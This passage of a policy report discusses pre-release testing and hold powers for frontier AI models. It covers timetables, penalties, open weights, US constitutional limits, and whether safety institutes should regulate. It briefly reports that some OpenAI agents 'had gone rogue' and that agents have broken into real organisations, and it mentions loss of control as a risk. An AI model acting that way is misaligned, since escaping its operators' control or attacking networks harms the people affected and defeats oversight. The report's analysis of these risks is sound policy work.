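A government can go beyond recommendations without licensing every model. The table shows how five intermediate powers would apply to the earlier example, in which testers find a weakness on day 15, the launch is due on day 22, and a tested repair would be ready for launch on day 28.

| Power | What it would change in the example | How it can fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
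| Compelled access | Testers can keep working after day 21 | The launch goes ahead anyway |
| Duty to respond | The developer must explain before launch why it won't wait for the repair | A polite refusal satisfies the law |
| Compulsory publication | Customers learn on day 22 that the weakness is still there | Attackers learn it too, or the report is too vague to help |
| Time-limited hold | The launch moves to day 28 | The hold runs out before the repair is ready, or officials use it as a threat in another dispute |
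| Conditional release | The model launches on day 22 without its cyber features, or only for vetted users | Users get around the limits, or officials favour certain customers |

Requirements to give testers access, answer their findings and publish the exchange are inexpensive and fairly easy to defend in court, but each lets the developer decide when to launch. They work best together, because a developer subject to all three has less room to ignore a finding, although the history of the NTSB suggests that it might still refuse an expensive change.

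Conditional release has already happened without a law designed for it. On 26 June 2026 the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to about 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories. Around the same time, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to organisations vetted by the White House, which had requested the limit. Dean Ball, the main author of the administration's AI Action Plan, who was about to join OpenAI, said the government's requirements "change constantly and are always a secret", according to Lau and colleagues. A law could keep this flexibility but require officials to publish the conditions and apply them equally to every company.

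Belfield suggests that a regulator could also set conditions that don't concern customers, such as requiring more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. Anthropic's list of remedies includes stopping a company from deploying further covered models until it corrects a violation. That could be a strong incentive because it puts the company's next product at risk as well as its current one.

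### A timetable with one extension

Here is how a hold could work with fixed dates. The numbers are illustrative.

| Day | Step | What happens if officials do nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | The developer submits a nearly final model, with the required access and documents | – |
| 3 | Testers confirm that the submission is complete or list everything missing | It counts as complete |
| 15 | Testers send their first serious findings | The review continues |
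| 20 | The developer replies in writing | – |
| 30 | The agency may order a hold of up to 15 days, with written reasons | The developer may release the model |
| 33 | The agency asks a federal judge to confirm the hold | The hold ends |
| 45 | The judge must have ruled, and may grant one 15-day extension | The hold ends |
| 60 | The extension ends, unless the court has ordered a longer ban after a full hearing | The developer may release the model |

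In the earlier example, the repair passed its retest on day 27, so under this timetable the developer could release the model on day 30 without a hold. If the testers had found the weakness on day 25 instead of day 15, the retest would have ended on day 37, and the agency could have ordered a hold on day 30 and lifted it on day 38.

The judge's role is the part most likely to cause trouble. Federal judges often rule on emergency requests within days, but few of them know much about AI. They could appoint a technical expert. The law could also send every case to one court so that its judges build up experience, and Anthropic's draft bill would do this with a court in Washington. An appeal inside the agency would be quicker but much less independent.

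Congress would also have to decide who can appeal. The order on Fable 5 hurt Anthropic's customers as well as Anthropic, and one legal technology company, Legion LegalTech, sued over the harm to its developers in Canada. If only the developer could appeal, customers would have to rely on a company that might prefer to stay on good terms with the government, but letting every customer challenge a 15-day hold would overwhelm the court.

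### What a 30-day wait would cost

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests in its Capabilities Index. The median lead at the top of that index is about 49 days. A 30-day wait is about 61% of that lead, which sounds ruinous for a company that has spent billions of dollars to be first.

The actual delay should usually be shorter, because developers already spend time testing a finished model. A company that would have given outsiders 37 days before launch, as in the example at the start of this report, would lose no time if it submitted the model on the first of those days. If the launch were planned for day 22, the basic review would delay it by eight days, or 16% of the median lead. An extension that held the model until day 60 would bring the delay to 38 days, or 78% of the median lead.

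How much a delay hurts a developer also depends on who else has to wait. If two rivals both face the 30-day rule, the one that submits first still launches first, with the same lead. It loses time only against competitors outside the law, such as foreign companies or developers below the threshold.

Delaying a release can also harm the public. A hospital may wait an extra month for a useful tool, and network defenders may wait for a model that finds flaws before criminals do. The law could let selected defenders use the model during the review, much as the executive order provides for trusted partners. Thirty days therefore seems reasonable for a model with possible catastrophic uses, provided the review starts early and extensions are rare, but it would be hard to justify for every product update.

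### Secrecy, penalties and funding

The law must specify what gets published. The obvious compromise is to publish the standard and the outcome but keep the test questions and attack methods private. Engineers can't follow a standard they can't see, and a company can't easily challenge a decision without reading the reasons for it. But publishing everything would help attackers and spoil the tests. If part of the evidence is classified, lawyers with security clearance could review it for the developer, and a judge could examine it in private. Anthropic would let evaluators publish their criticisms as long as they don't disclose confidential information.

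The law must set penalties higher than what a company gains by violating it. If a company ignores a 30-day wait and earns an extra $10 million a day by launching early, it gains $300 million. A fine of $1 million a day would take back only $30 million of that. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow fines of up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order, or up to $600 million over 30 days. Fixed fines deter companies less as they grow, so Anthropic proposes penalties that rise with global revenue and repeated violations. The FRONTIER Act also provides for criminal penalties, according to WLRN. These might deter executives who would treat a fine as a business expense, but they could also make employees afraid to admit mistakes.

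The testing body needs enough money to meet the deadline. If six companies each submit four models a year, it will have two 30-day reviews under way on average, and perhaps five or six when launches bunch together. At a hypothetical $2 million per review, that is $48 million a year, nearly five times the US centre's budget. The House draft would authorise $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

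Fees from developers would be steadier. Drug companies already pay the FDA millions of dollars for a typical new-drug application. A developer should owe the same fee whether or not its model passes, and the money should go to a common fund, so that the fees don't reward leniency.

### Open weights and foreign developers

A hold on release is most valuable for open-weight models, because nobody can recall them once they are released. Users can also remove the safeguards, so the test should measure what the model can do without them and after some retraining.

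Exempting open-weight models, as the White House framework reportedly does, protects researchers and small companies that depend on them, but it also lets a developer avoid review by publishing the weights. Treating open-weight models more strictly than closed ones might push American users toward Chinese models that nobody in the United States has reviewed. A compromise would be for the developer to offer the model first as an online service, which it can still withdraw, and to publish the weights only after a period without serious incidents.

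The law must also specify who is responsible for a modified copy of a model. Thousands of people may retrain an open-weight model, and most of them could not afford a review. It seems reasonable to hold the original publisher responsible, along with anyone who does a very large amount of further training.

A law can require foreign companies that sell to Americans to submit their models like anyone else. A foreign developer that only puts its weights online is much harder to regulate. The government could make large American cloud companies wait for a review before hosting the model, or it could refuse to buy the model itself. Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act would take the second approach by barring Chinese open-weight models from government devices. Neither measure would stop a criminal from downloading the weights.

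Under Belfield's proposal, companies could gather large numbers of advanced chips only if they accepted oversight, and countries without a certified system of regulation could not import the chips. This could work while a few manufacturers control the supply, but allies would have to cooperate, and more efficient training methods would weaken it.

Friendly countries could also accept each other's tests. If the United States and the United Kingdom each required a 30-day review, a developer would wait 60 days if the reviews ran one after the other, but only 30 if they ran at the same time.

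### Constitutional objections in the United States

The First Amendment is the most serious obstacle to a hold. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means stopping speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made cinemas submit films to a censorship board. The Court allowed such systems only if the censor carried the burden of proof, went to court within a short fixed time if it wanted to ban a film, and got a prompt judicial decision. The timetable above follows those rules by making the agency go to the judge and ending the hold if it doesn't.

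Courts haven't settled whether releasing a model is speech. The closest case concerned Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish encryption software that the government treated as a controlled export. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that the export licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint on his source code. That ruling isn't binding, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the judges reached a decision. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that source code is protected speech.

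The panel in Bernstein's case reasoned that experts use source code to explain ideas to each other. That is less true of model weights, which are billions of numbers that hardly anyone reads. The government could argue that it is regulating what a machine does, as it already does for aircraft software. This argument looks fairly strong for an agent that breaks into networks, but it is weaker for a model that explains how to make a pathogen, because the danger is in what the model says. Publishing open weights also looks more like speech than selling a service does.

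Requiring developers to publish raises a related problem, since the First Amendment also limits the government's power to make companies speak. A requirement to publish facts about test results is easier to defend than one to publish an opinion the company disputes. It would be legally safer for the government to publish its own findings than to make the developer adopt them.

Compelled access may count as a search under the Fourth Amendment. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court rejected a rule that let police inspect hotel guest records on demand, because hotel owners could be punished for refusing before a neutral person had reviewed the demand. A testing law can address this problem by letting a developer object to a judge before any penalty applies. Courts allow freer inspection of a few closely regulated industries, such as gun dealing and mining, but they haven't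 decided whether frontier AI is one of them.

Trade secrets are property, so the government may owe compensation if it discloses them. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that disclosing data a pesticide maker had submitted to the government could be a taking of property if the law had guaranteed secrecy, but not if the company had submitted the data knowing that the law allowed disclosure. A testing law should therefore state in advance what officials may keep, share and publish. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), however, the court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government could grant in exchange for property. A developer could argue that the same applies to permission to sell software.

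The last objection is that Congress may hand over too much of its power. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and in recent years the Supreme Court has required clear authorisation for agency decisions of great economic importance. A law that let officials stop any "unsafe" model would be more open to legal challenge than one that named the dangers, the test, the maximum length of a hold and the remedies. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the court accepted a private company helping to run a telephone subsidy programme because a federal agency kept control of the decisions. A private evaluator could therefore probably advise on a release, but giving it a final veto would be legally risky.

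Large fines may require a jury trial. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission couldn't impose civil penalties for fraud through its own judges. A testing agency might therefore have to sue for penalties in an ordinary court, which would take far longer than a 30-day review.

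## Should the institutes stay advisory or become regulators

A law could let the government hold back a model without giving that power to an AI safety institute. A minister, a court or a new regulator could decide instead, using the institute's results. People who want mandatory testing may therefore disagree about who should decide after the test.

### Who wants what

British governments have so far wanted the UK's institute to advise rather than regulate. According to a UK Parliament document, it "is not a regulator itself and will not determine government regulation". But Bracknell News reported that, at the end of the Bletchley summit, Rishi Sunak thought "binding requirements" would probably be necessary, though he wanted to move quickly without them.

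Kanishka Narayan, who became Britain's first cabinet-level AI minister in July 2026 according to Akin Gump's *First Cabinet-Level UK AI Minister* (2026), holds a similar view. In an interview summarised in ITPro's *Reports*, he was willing to consider a law that forced testing before release, but said the priority was public safety rather than "obsessing only with the mechanism". For now, the government relies on regulation at the point of use, as a minister repeated in the May transcript on Westminster Brief. That can work for a bank or a hospital, which already has a regulator, but not for a criminal who uses a model to break into networks, because no regulator supervises them.

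Serving directors rarely say in public whether their institutes should become regulators, perhaps because asking for powers would mean criticising the ministers they work for. Elham Tabassi, the US centre's first chief technology officer, has since left government. In summer 2026 Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy published advice on how to design an American AI regulator.

OpenAI supports mandatory testing but would leave the decision to launch with the developer. On 9 September 2026, its chief global affairs officer asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national regulation in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) notes that some of OpenAI's own agents had gone rogue before the request. For the details, Lehane pointed to a plan that OpenAI had published in June. Under that plan, the US centre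 would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release, and developers would have to publish the findings and their response. But the centre could not "approve or block deployments", and a developer could launch without penalty if the centre missed its deadline.

OpenAI's position may have changed since June. In a September post, Lehane also called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, but did not say who would enforce them.

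Anthropic wants the government to have the final say over the release of AI models. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, by its chief executive, Amodei, compares models to aircraft and argues that the government should be able to block or reverse a release. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic had supported only disclosure rules, because nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take. In June 2026 Axios judged that its new proposals went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington. By November there were several bills in Congress that would give the government similar powers.

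Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposes a standards body like FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, models would have to pass them before being sold in the United States.

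Amodei and Hassabis want bodies that can limit access to dangerous systems. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) concluded that OpenAI's Sam Altman does too, but that doesn't fit OpenAI's blueprint. The companies' motives are also open to question. Fortune (2026) quotes an expert who doubted that preventing a catastrophe was OpenAI's only reason for asking for tougher rules in California, since large developers can afford compliance more easily than small ones.

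The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argued in 2024 that UK AISI's tests needed a legal framework, with powers to get access to models and keep unsafe ones off the market. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) had argued that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough and that a supervisory authority might need enforcement powers or a licensing system. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) treats the lack of regulatory powers as a defining feature of the British, American and Japanese institutes, and reports critics' worry that closeness to industry could make the institutes less impartial.

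American legislators who want a power to stop releases would mostly give it to the commerce secretary, the NSA, the secretary of homeland security or a new department rather than to the US centre. Even among supporters of binding rules, few seem to want the existing testers to make that decision.

### Do developers tell more to a body that can't punish them?

The main argument for keeping the institutes advisory is that developers will be more open with them than with regulators. In 2025, UK AISI's staff met OpenAI's engineers about once a week while attacking the company's safeguards. An engineer at one of these meetings might mention a weakness the testers had missed, but might ask a lawyer first if the testers could stop the launch.

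Aviation offers some evidence. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Several weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no national system for warning pilots at other airlines.

The FAA started a reporting scheme in 1975. Because the FAA also punishes pilots, it arranged for NASA, which has no power over them, to collect the reports starting in 1976. NASA removes the names before passing on the lessons. The FAA normally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. NASA has received around two million reports, but nobody knows how many pilots would have written to the FAA directly, and some report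 mainly to get the waiver.

Danish air traffic controllers used to report few of their mistakes because they feared prosecution and newspaper stories. A 2001 law made reporting compulsory, kept the reports confidential and protected controllers who reported within 72 hours, except in cases such as accidents or drunkenness. According to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by an international group of aviation safety specialists, controllers filed about 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before.

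Much of that increase came from minor events that controllers had not previously reported. Reports of aircraft getting too close together, which are more comparable, rose roughly threefold, from about 15 to between 40 and 50. However, Denmark changed several things at once and had no comparison group. The aviation regulator kept its power to punish in other cases. Protection for the reports seems to have made controllers more candid, so a body may not need to give up its enforcement powers to be told about mistakes.

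Research on companies complicates the argument further. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) studied a US Environmental Protection Agency programme that reduced penalties for companies that reported their own violations. Facilities were more likely to report violations if the agency had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action against them, which is the opposite of what the candour argument predicts. But inspectors don't choose facilities at random, so some of those facilities may have had more violations to report.

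David Levine, Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) avoided that problem by studying workplaces that California's safety regulator had picked at random for inspection. They compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar uninspected ones. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. Employers could have produced these declines by hiding injuries, but serious injuries, which are harder to hide, fell as well as minor ones. In this case, inspectors who could fine employers made workplaces safer without obviously making injury reports less honest.

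None of this research involved AI developers, which are harder to keep anonymous than pilots. NASA can protect a pilot by removing their name because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. There are only about five leading AI developers, so a description of the model would usually reveal the company.

The candour argument also depends on what the institute wants the developer to do. As an invented example, suppose 100 models each have a serious problem. An advisory institute learns of 90 of them, while an institute that can stop releases learns of only 70 because developers tell it less.

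| | Advisory institute | Institute that can stop a release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problems it learns about | 90 | 70 |
| If the remedy is a cheap repair | Developers make 85%, or about 77 | Developers make 95%, or about 67 |
| If the remedy is a costly delay | Developers accept 5%, or about 5 | Developers accept 90%, or 63 |

With these numbers, the advisory institute gets ten more cheap repairs, but the one with legal power gets 58 more delays. The institute with legal power would still get more delays if it learned of only six problems. Preserving candour is therefore a good reason not to punish companies for the small faults they report, but it does little to justify denying the government the power to delay a dangerous release.

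### Other reasons to keep the testers advisory

A body that approves a model has a reason to play down later evidence that the model is dangerous. David Graham, a drug safety scientist at the FDA, described this conflict to a Senate committee in 2004, after Merck withdrew Vioxx. He said the officials who approved a drug were also responsible for acting on later evidence against it. Congress made the NTSB independent of the transport regulators partly to avoid such a conflict.

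An advisory institute also has a reputation to protect. If UK AISI reports that a model's safeguards are strong and someone breaks them a week later, it will be embarrassed, but less than a regulator that had approved the model for release. A regulator could reduce the problem by having a different team review models after launch.

Defenders of the advisory model also point to the kind of people it attracts. The AI Security Institute calls itself a research organisation, and many of its staff could earn more at a developer. They might leave if their work consisted of preparing cases for lawyers. A regulator would also need stricter rules about hiring from the companies it oversees. Like the European Commission's rules on outside experts, these could exclude some of the people who know frontier models best.

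Testing methods also change faster than regulations. An institute can drop a poor test in the middle of an evaluation, while a regulator that stops a launch has to show a judge that it used a fair and established test. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that experts have not agreed on how to measure loss of control, or even the ability to help with cyber-attacks and weapons. Amodei acknowledges that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and that by the time a technology's effects are clear, it can be too late to manage them easily. He thinks the risks are now clear enough to act. That seems right for cyber-attacks, where agents have already broken into real organisations, but it is less clear for loss of control, because nobody knows which test result should justify stopping a release.

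Other regulators employ researchers, and a law can set the general standard while leaving the test methods to guidance that officials can update quickly. Companies would then be less certain which tests they have to pass. Changing methods are therefore a better reason to expect slow or unpredictable regulation than to think regulation is impossible.

The last argument is that a small institute with a veto would be an obvious target for lobbying. In the earlier example, a company that ignored a 30-day wait gained $300 million by launching early, which is thirty times the US centre's annual budget. The company could spend a tenth of that gain on lawyers and lobbyists and still outspend the centre.

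The US centre came under heavy political pressure in 2026 even though it had no veto. An official can quietly soften an adviser's report, but a regulator that reverses a decision may have to justify the change in court. A veto would still give politicians a new way to punish companies they dislike, which is why Anthropic wants the same standards for every developer and quick access to a judge. In an emergency, its framework would let the agency act before going to court, but the measure would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

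Giving the power to a private body would not remove the pressure. Fortune (2026) reports that the leading developers would fund Hassabis's proposed organisation. He wants independent members to hold a majority on its board, which would help, but they would still know that the developers pay for the tests.

### The case for a power to stop releases

The history of the NTSB and the lack of any documented delay at an AI institute's request both suggest that advice works poorly when it is expensive to follow. The economic explanation is that a developer bears only part of the damage from an attack. Suppose a delay would cost a developer $60 million and prevent a 2% chance of an attack that does $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $200 million, so the delay is worthwhile for society. But if lawsuits and lost customers would cost the developer only $1 billion after an attack, its own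 expected loss is $20 million, which is less than the cost of the delay, so it will make more money by launching on time.

Opponents of regulation can reply that courts could make developers pay for more of the damage their models cause. In principle, that would give developers the right incentive without anyone reviewing models in advance. OpenAI's blueprint includes liability for severe harm, but the Institute for Security and Technology points out that it states this as a single principle and leaves lawmakers to write a workable standard. It may also be impossible to prove which model helped an attacker, and a developer can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth. Liability is therefore more useful for moderate harms than for the disasters the institutes worry about most.

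Lehane wrote in July, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, that the US centre could shift safety toward preventing harm. If the remedy is expensive, prevention would require either a company willing to accept the cost or an official able to impose it.

Supporters of regulation also point out that voluntary access can end. When Anthropic announced its framework, it said it already submitted its systems to both institutes before deployment. By September it had released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI, probably because the US government wanted to test American models first. A statutory right of access would have protected the US centre if a company decided to stop submitting its models.

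It would have done much less for Britain. Parliament could ban the sale of untested models in the UK, but it could not make an American company disobey its own government. The company might also launch elsewhere first. Narayan told Reuters that Britain's access to models before release was "really, really unique" and that only the US had the same. A government that believes this may hesitate to threaten companies whose cooperation it needs. The European Union can be stricter because few developers would want to lose its market.

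People may also feel safer than they should because a government body has tested a model. When the UK government promised in 2023 that developers would no longer mark their own homework, a listener could reasonably have concluded that someone else would decide whether a model was safe enough.

It is unknown how many people believe UK AISI can stop a release. In a 2025 survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, nearly nine in ten British respondents thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of a seriously harmful AI product, but this doesn't show whether they think UK AISI already has that power. If they do, the simplest solution is to state in every report that the institute cannot stop a release. A regulator's approval could create even more false confidence, because customers might take a pass on a limited set of tests as proof that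 the model is safe.

The remaining argument is about legitimacy. A chief executive who launches a risky model imposes the risk on people who never agreed to it and cannot vote the executive out. OpenAI accepts much of this argument in its blueprint, which states that no single lab should decide the pace of AI innovation but leaves each launch decision to the developer.

A sceptic could answer that governments aren't automatically more accountable. In June 2026 presidential advisers and business leaders argued in private over the order that took Fable 5 off the market, and the public had little chance to judge their reasons. Supporters of regulation should therefore want more than a transfer of power to officials, because an accountable decision needs a named decision-maker, published reasons and a court that can overturn it.

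### An institute that tests and a regulator that decides

A third option is to give the institute a legal right to test models and let a separate regulator decide whether they can be released. Anthropic's framework takes this approach, as does Mingyan Liu's proposal for the Federation of American Scientists. Liu accepts that adding another assessor would take extra time and money.

In the 21-day example, the testers would send their finding to the developer and the regulator on day 15. The developer would start the repair, and the regulator would have a week to decide whether to hold the launch. The testers could then check the repair without having to defend the hold, and could report that a finding was uncertain without effectively clearing the model.

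This arrangement addresses the worry that testers would defend their own decisions, and it lets researchers keep doing research. It does less to protect candour, because a developer knows that whatever it tells the testers will reach the regulator. A rule like Denmark's could help by barring the regulator from fining a company for a fault it reported promptly. The regulator could still impose a hold if the fault made the model dangerous, so honest reporting could still delay the company.

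The regulator would also need its own experts. If nobody there understood the tests, it would either accept every recommendation, making the testers the real decision-makers, or follow whichever side had the better lawyers. The institute and the regulator would therefore both have to hire from the same small group of specialists. Responsibility could also become unclear, because the institute might assume that the regulator would act, while the regulator might assume that a serious danger would have come with a stronger warning. Requiring the regulator to answer every serious finding in writing before launch would reduce that risk.

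In practice, the body that tests models and the body that decides on releases might not be very separate. The US centre belongs to the Commerce Department, so a commerce secretary who decided on releases would also be the testers' boss. Britain has no general regulator of AI releases and would have to create one or extend the powers of an existing regulator.

The EU has chosen the opposite design, where the Commission's AI Office can both evaluate models and start enforcement. So far its powers do not seem to have stopped companies from talking to it. OpenAI and Anthropic handed over documents voluntarily in 2026, though not enough to satisfy the office. Four months of enforcement is too little to show whether companies will become more guarded once the Commission starts imposing fines.

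### How Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission

The United States has already divided one powerful technical agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). A 1954 law gave the AEC the job of both encouraging nuclear power and regulating its safety. Critics accused it of neglecting safety to help the industry grow. Their case became stronger in 1972, when the AEC held hearings on the emergency systems that cool a reactor's core after a leak. Researchers from the AEC's own laboratories testified that they doubted the systems would work as well as the agency assumed.

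Congress abolished the AEC in 1974. From January 1975, a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed and inspected reactors. Nuclear research and development went to another agency, and later to the Department of Energy. Congress also gave the NRC its own research office so that it wouldn't have to rely entirely on laboratories whose job was to develop the technology.

The split solved the most obvious problem, since the officials who licensed reactors no longer worked for an agency that Congress also judged by how many reactors the country built. But the AEC's regulatory staff moved to the NRC and kept their habits. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that the old enthusiasm for promoting nuclear power still influenced the NRC, and that the agency concentrated on licensing new plants and gave too little attention to what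 went wrong in existing ones.

An earlier incident illustrates the second failure. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. The plant was running at low power and avoided serious damage. The NRC investigated and had the legal power to act, but it did not make sure that other plants learned about the operators' error. Eighteen months later, operators at Three Mile Island made much the same mistake.

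The NRC's formal independence did not protect it from politics either. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, before his term ended.

In 1974 Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to separate the promotion of nuclear power from its regulation. The split is often cited as a precedent for separating testers from regulators, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission still does research as well as issuing licences. The US centre's position is closer to the AEC's, because it both tests American models and argues against foreign regulation of them. If Congress ever gave the centre a say over releases, the AEC's history would be a good reason to move the advocacy to another body, but it is much weaker evidence on whether testers should also make release decisions.

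### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Most of the arguments rest on factual claims, so better evidence could settle some of the dispute. The table lists the main claims and what would help test them.

| Claim | Fact or value? | What would help to settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers share more with a body that can't punish them | Fact | Compare what the same company gives the EU's AI Office and UK AISI about the same model |
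| Testers who also decide defend their past decisions | Fact | Count how often each kind of body publicly corrects an earlier assessment |
| A regulator would lose researchers and use outdated tests | Fact | Compare staff turnover and the age of tests at the AI Office and the institutes |
| A veto would attract damaging lobbying | Fact, but how much is tolerable is a value | Publish meetings with companies and changes to draft decisions |
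| Companies reject advice that costs them a lot | Fact | Record every request for a delay and the developer's answer |
| Developers or governments can cut off voluntary access | Fact | Already happened; a list of missing models would show how often |
| The public mistakes testing for protection | Fact | Ask buyers what they think a government test means |
| An accountable body should decide about risks to the public | Value | Evidence can show how well such bodies perform, but not who has the right to decide |

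People who agree on all the facts could still disagree about how to weigh safety against the freedom to launch. Suppose a regulator delays 20 models by a month each, and one of them would otherwise have caused a serious cyber-attack. Someone who thinks the government should have to prove danger before interfering will consider the other 19 delays unjustified, while someone who thinks companies should have to show that the public is safe may find them acceptable, especially if the attack would have shut down hospitals. The answer may also depend on the kind of harm. A society can recover from most cyber-attacks, so it might accept advisory testing for those but still want a regulator with the power to block a model that could help someone start a pandemic.
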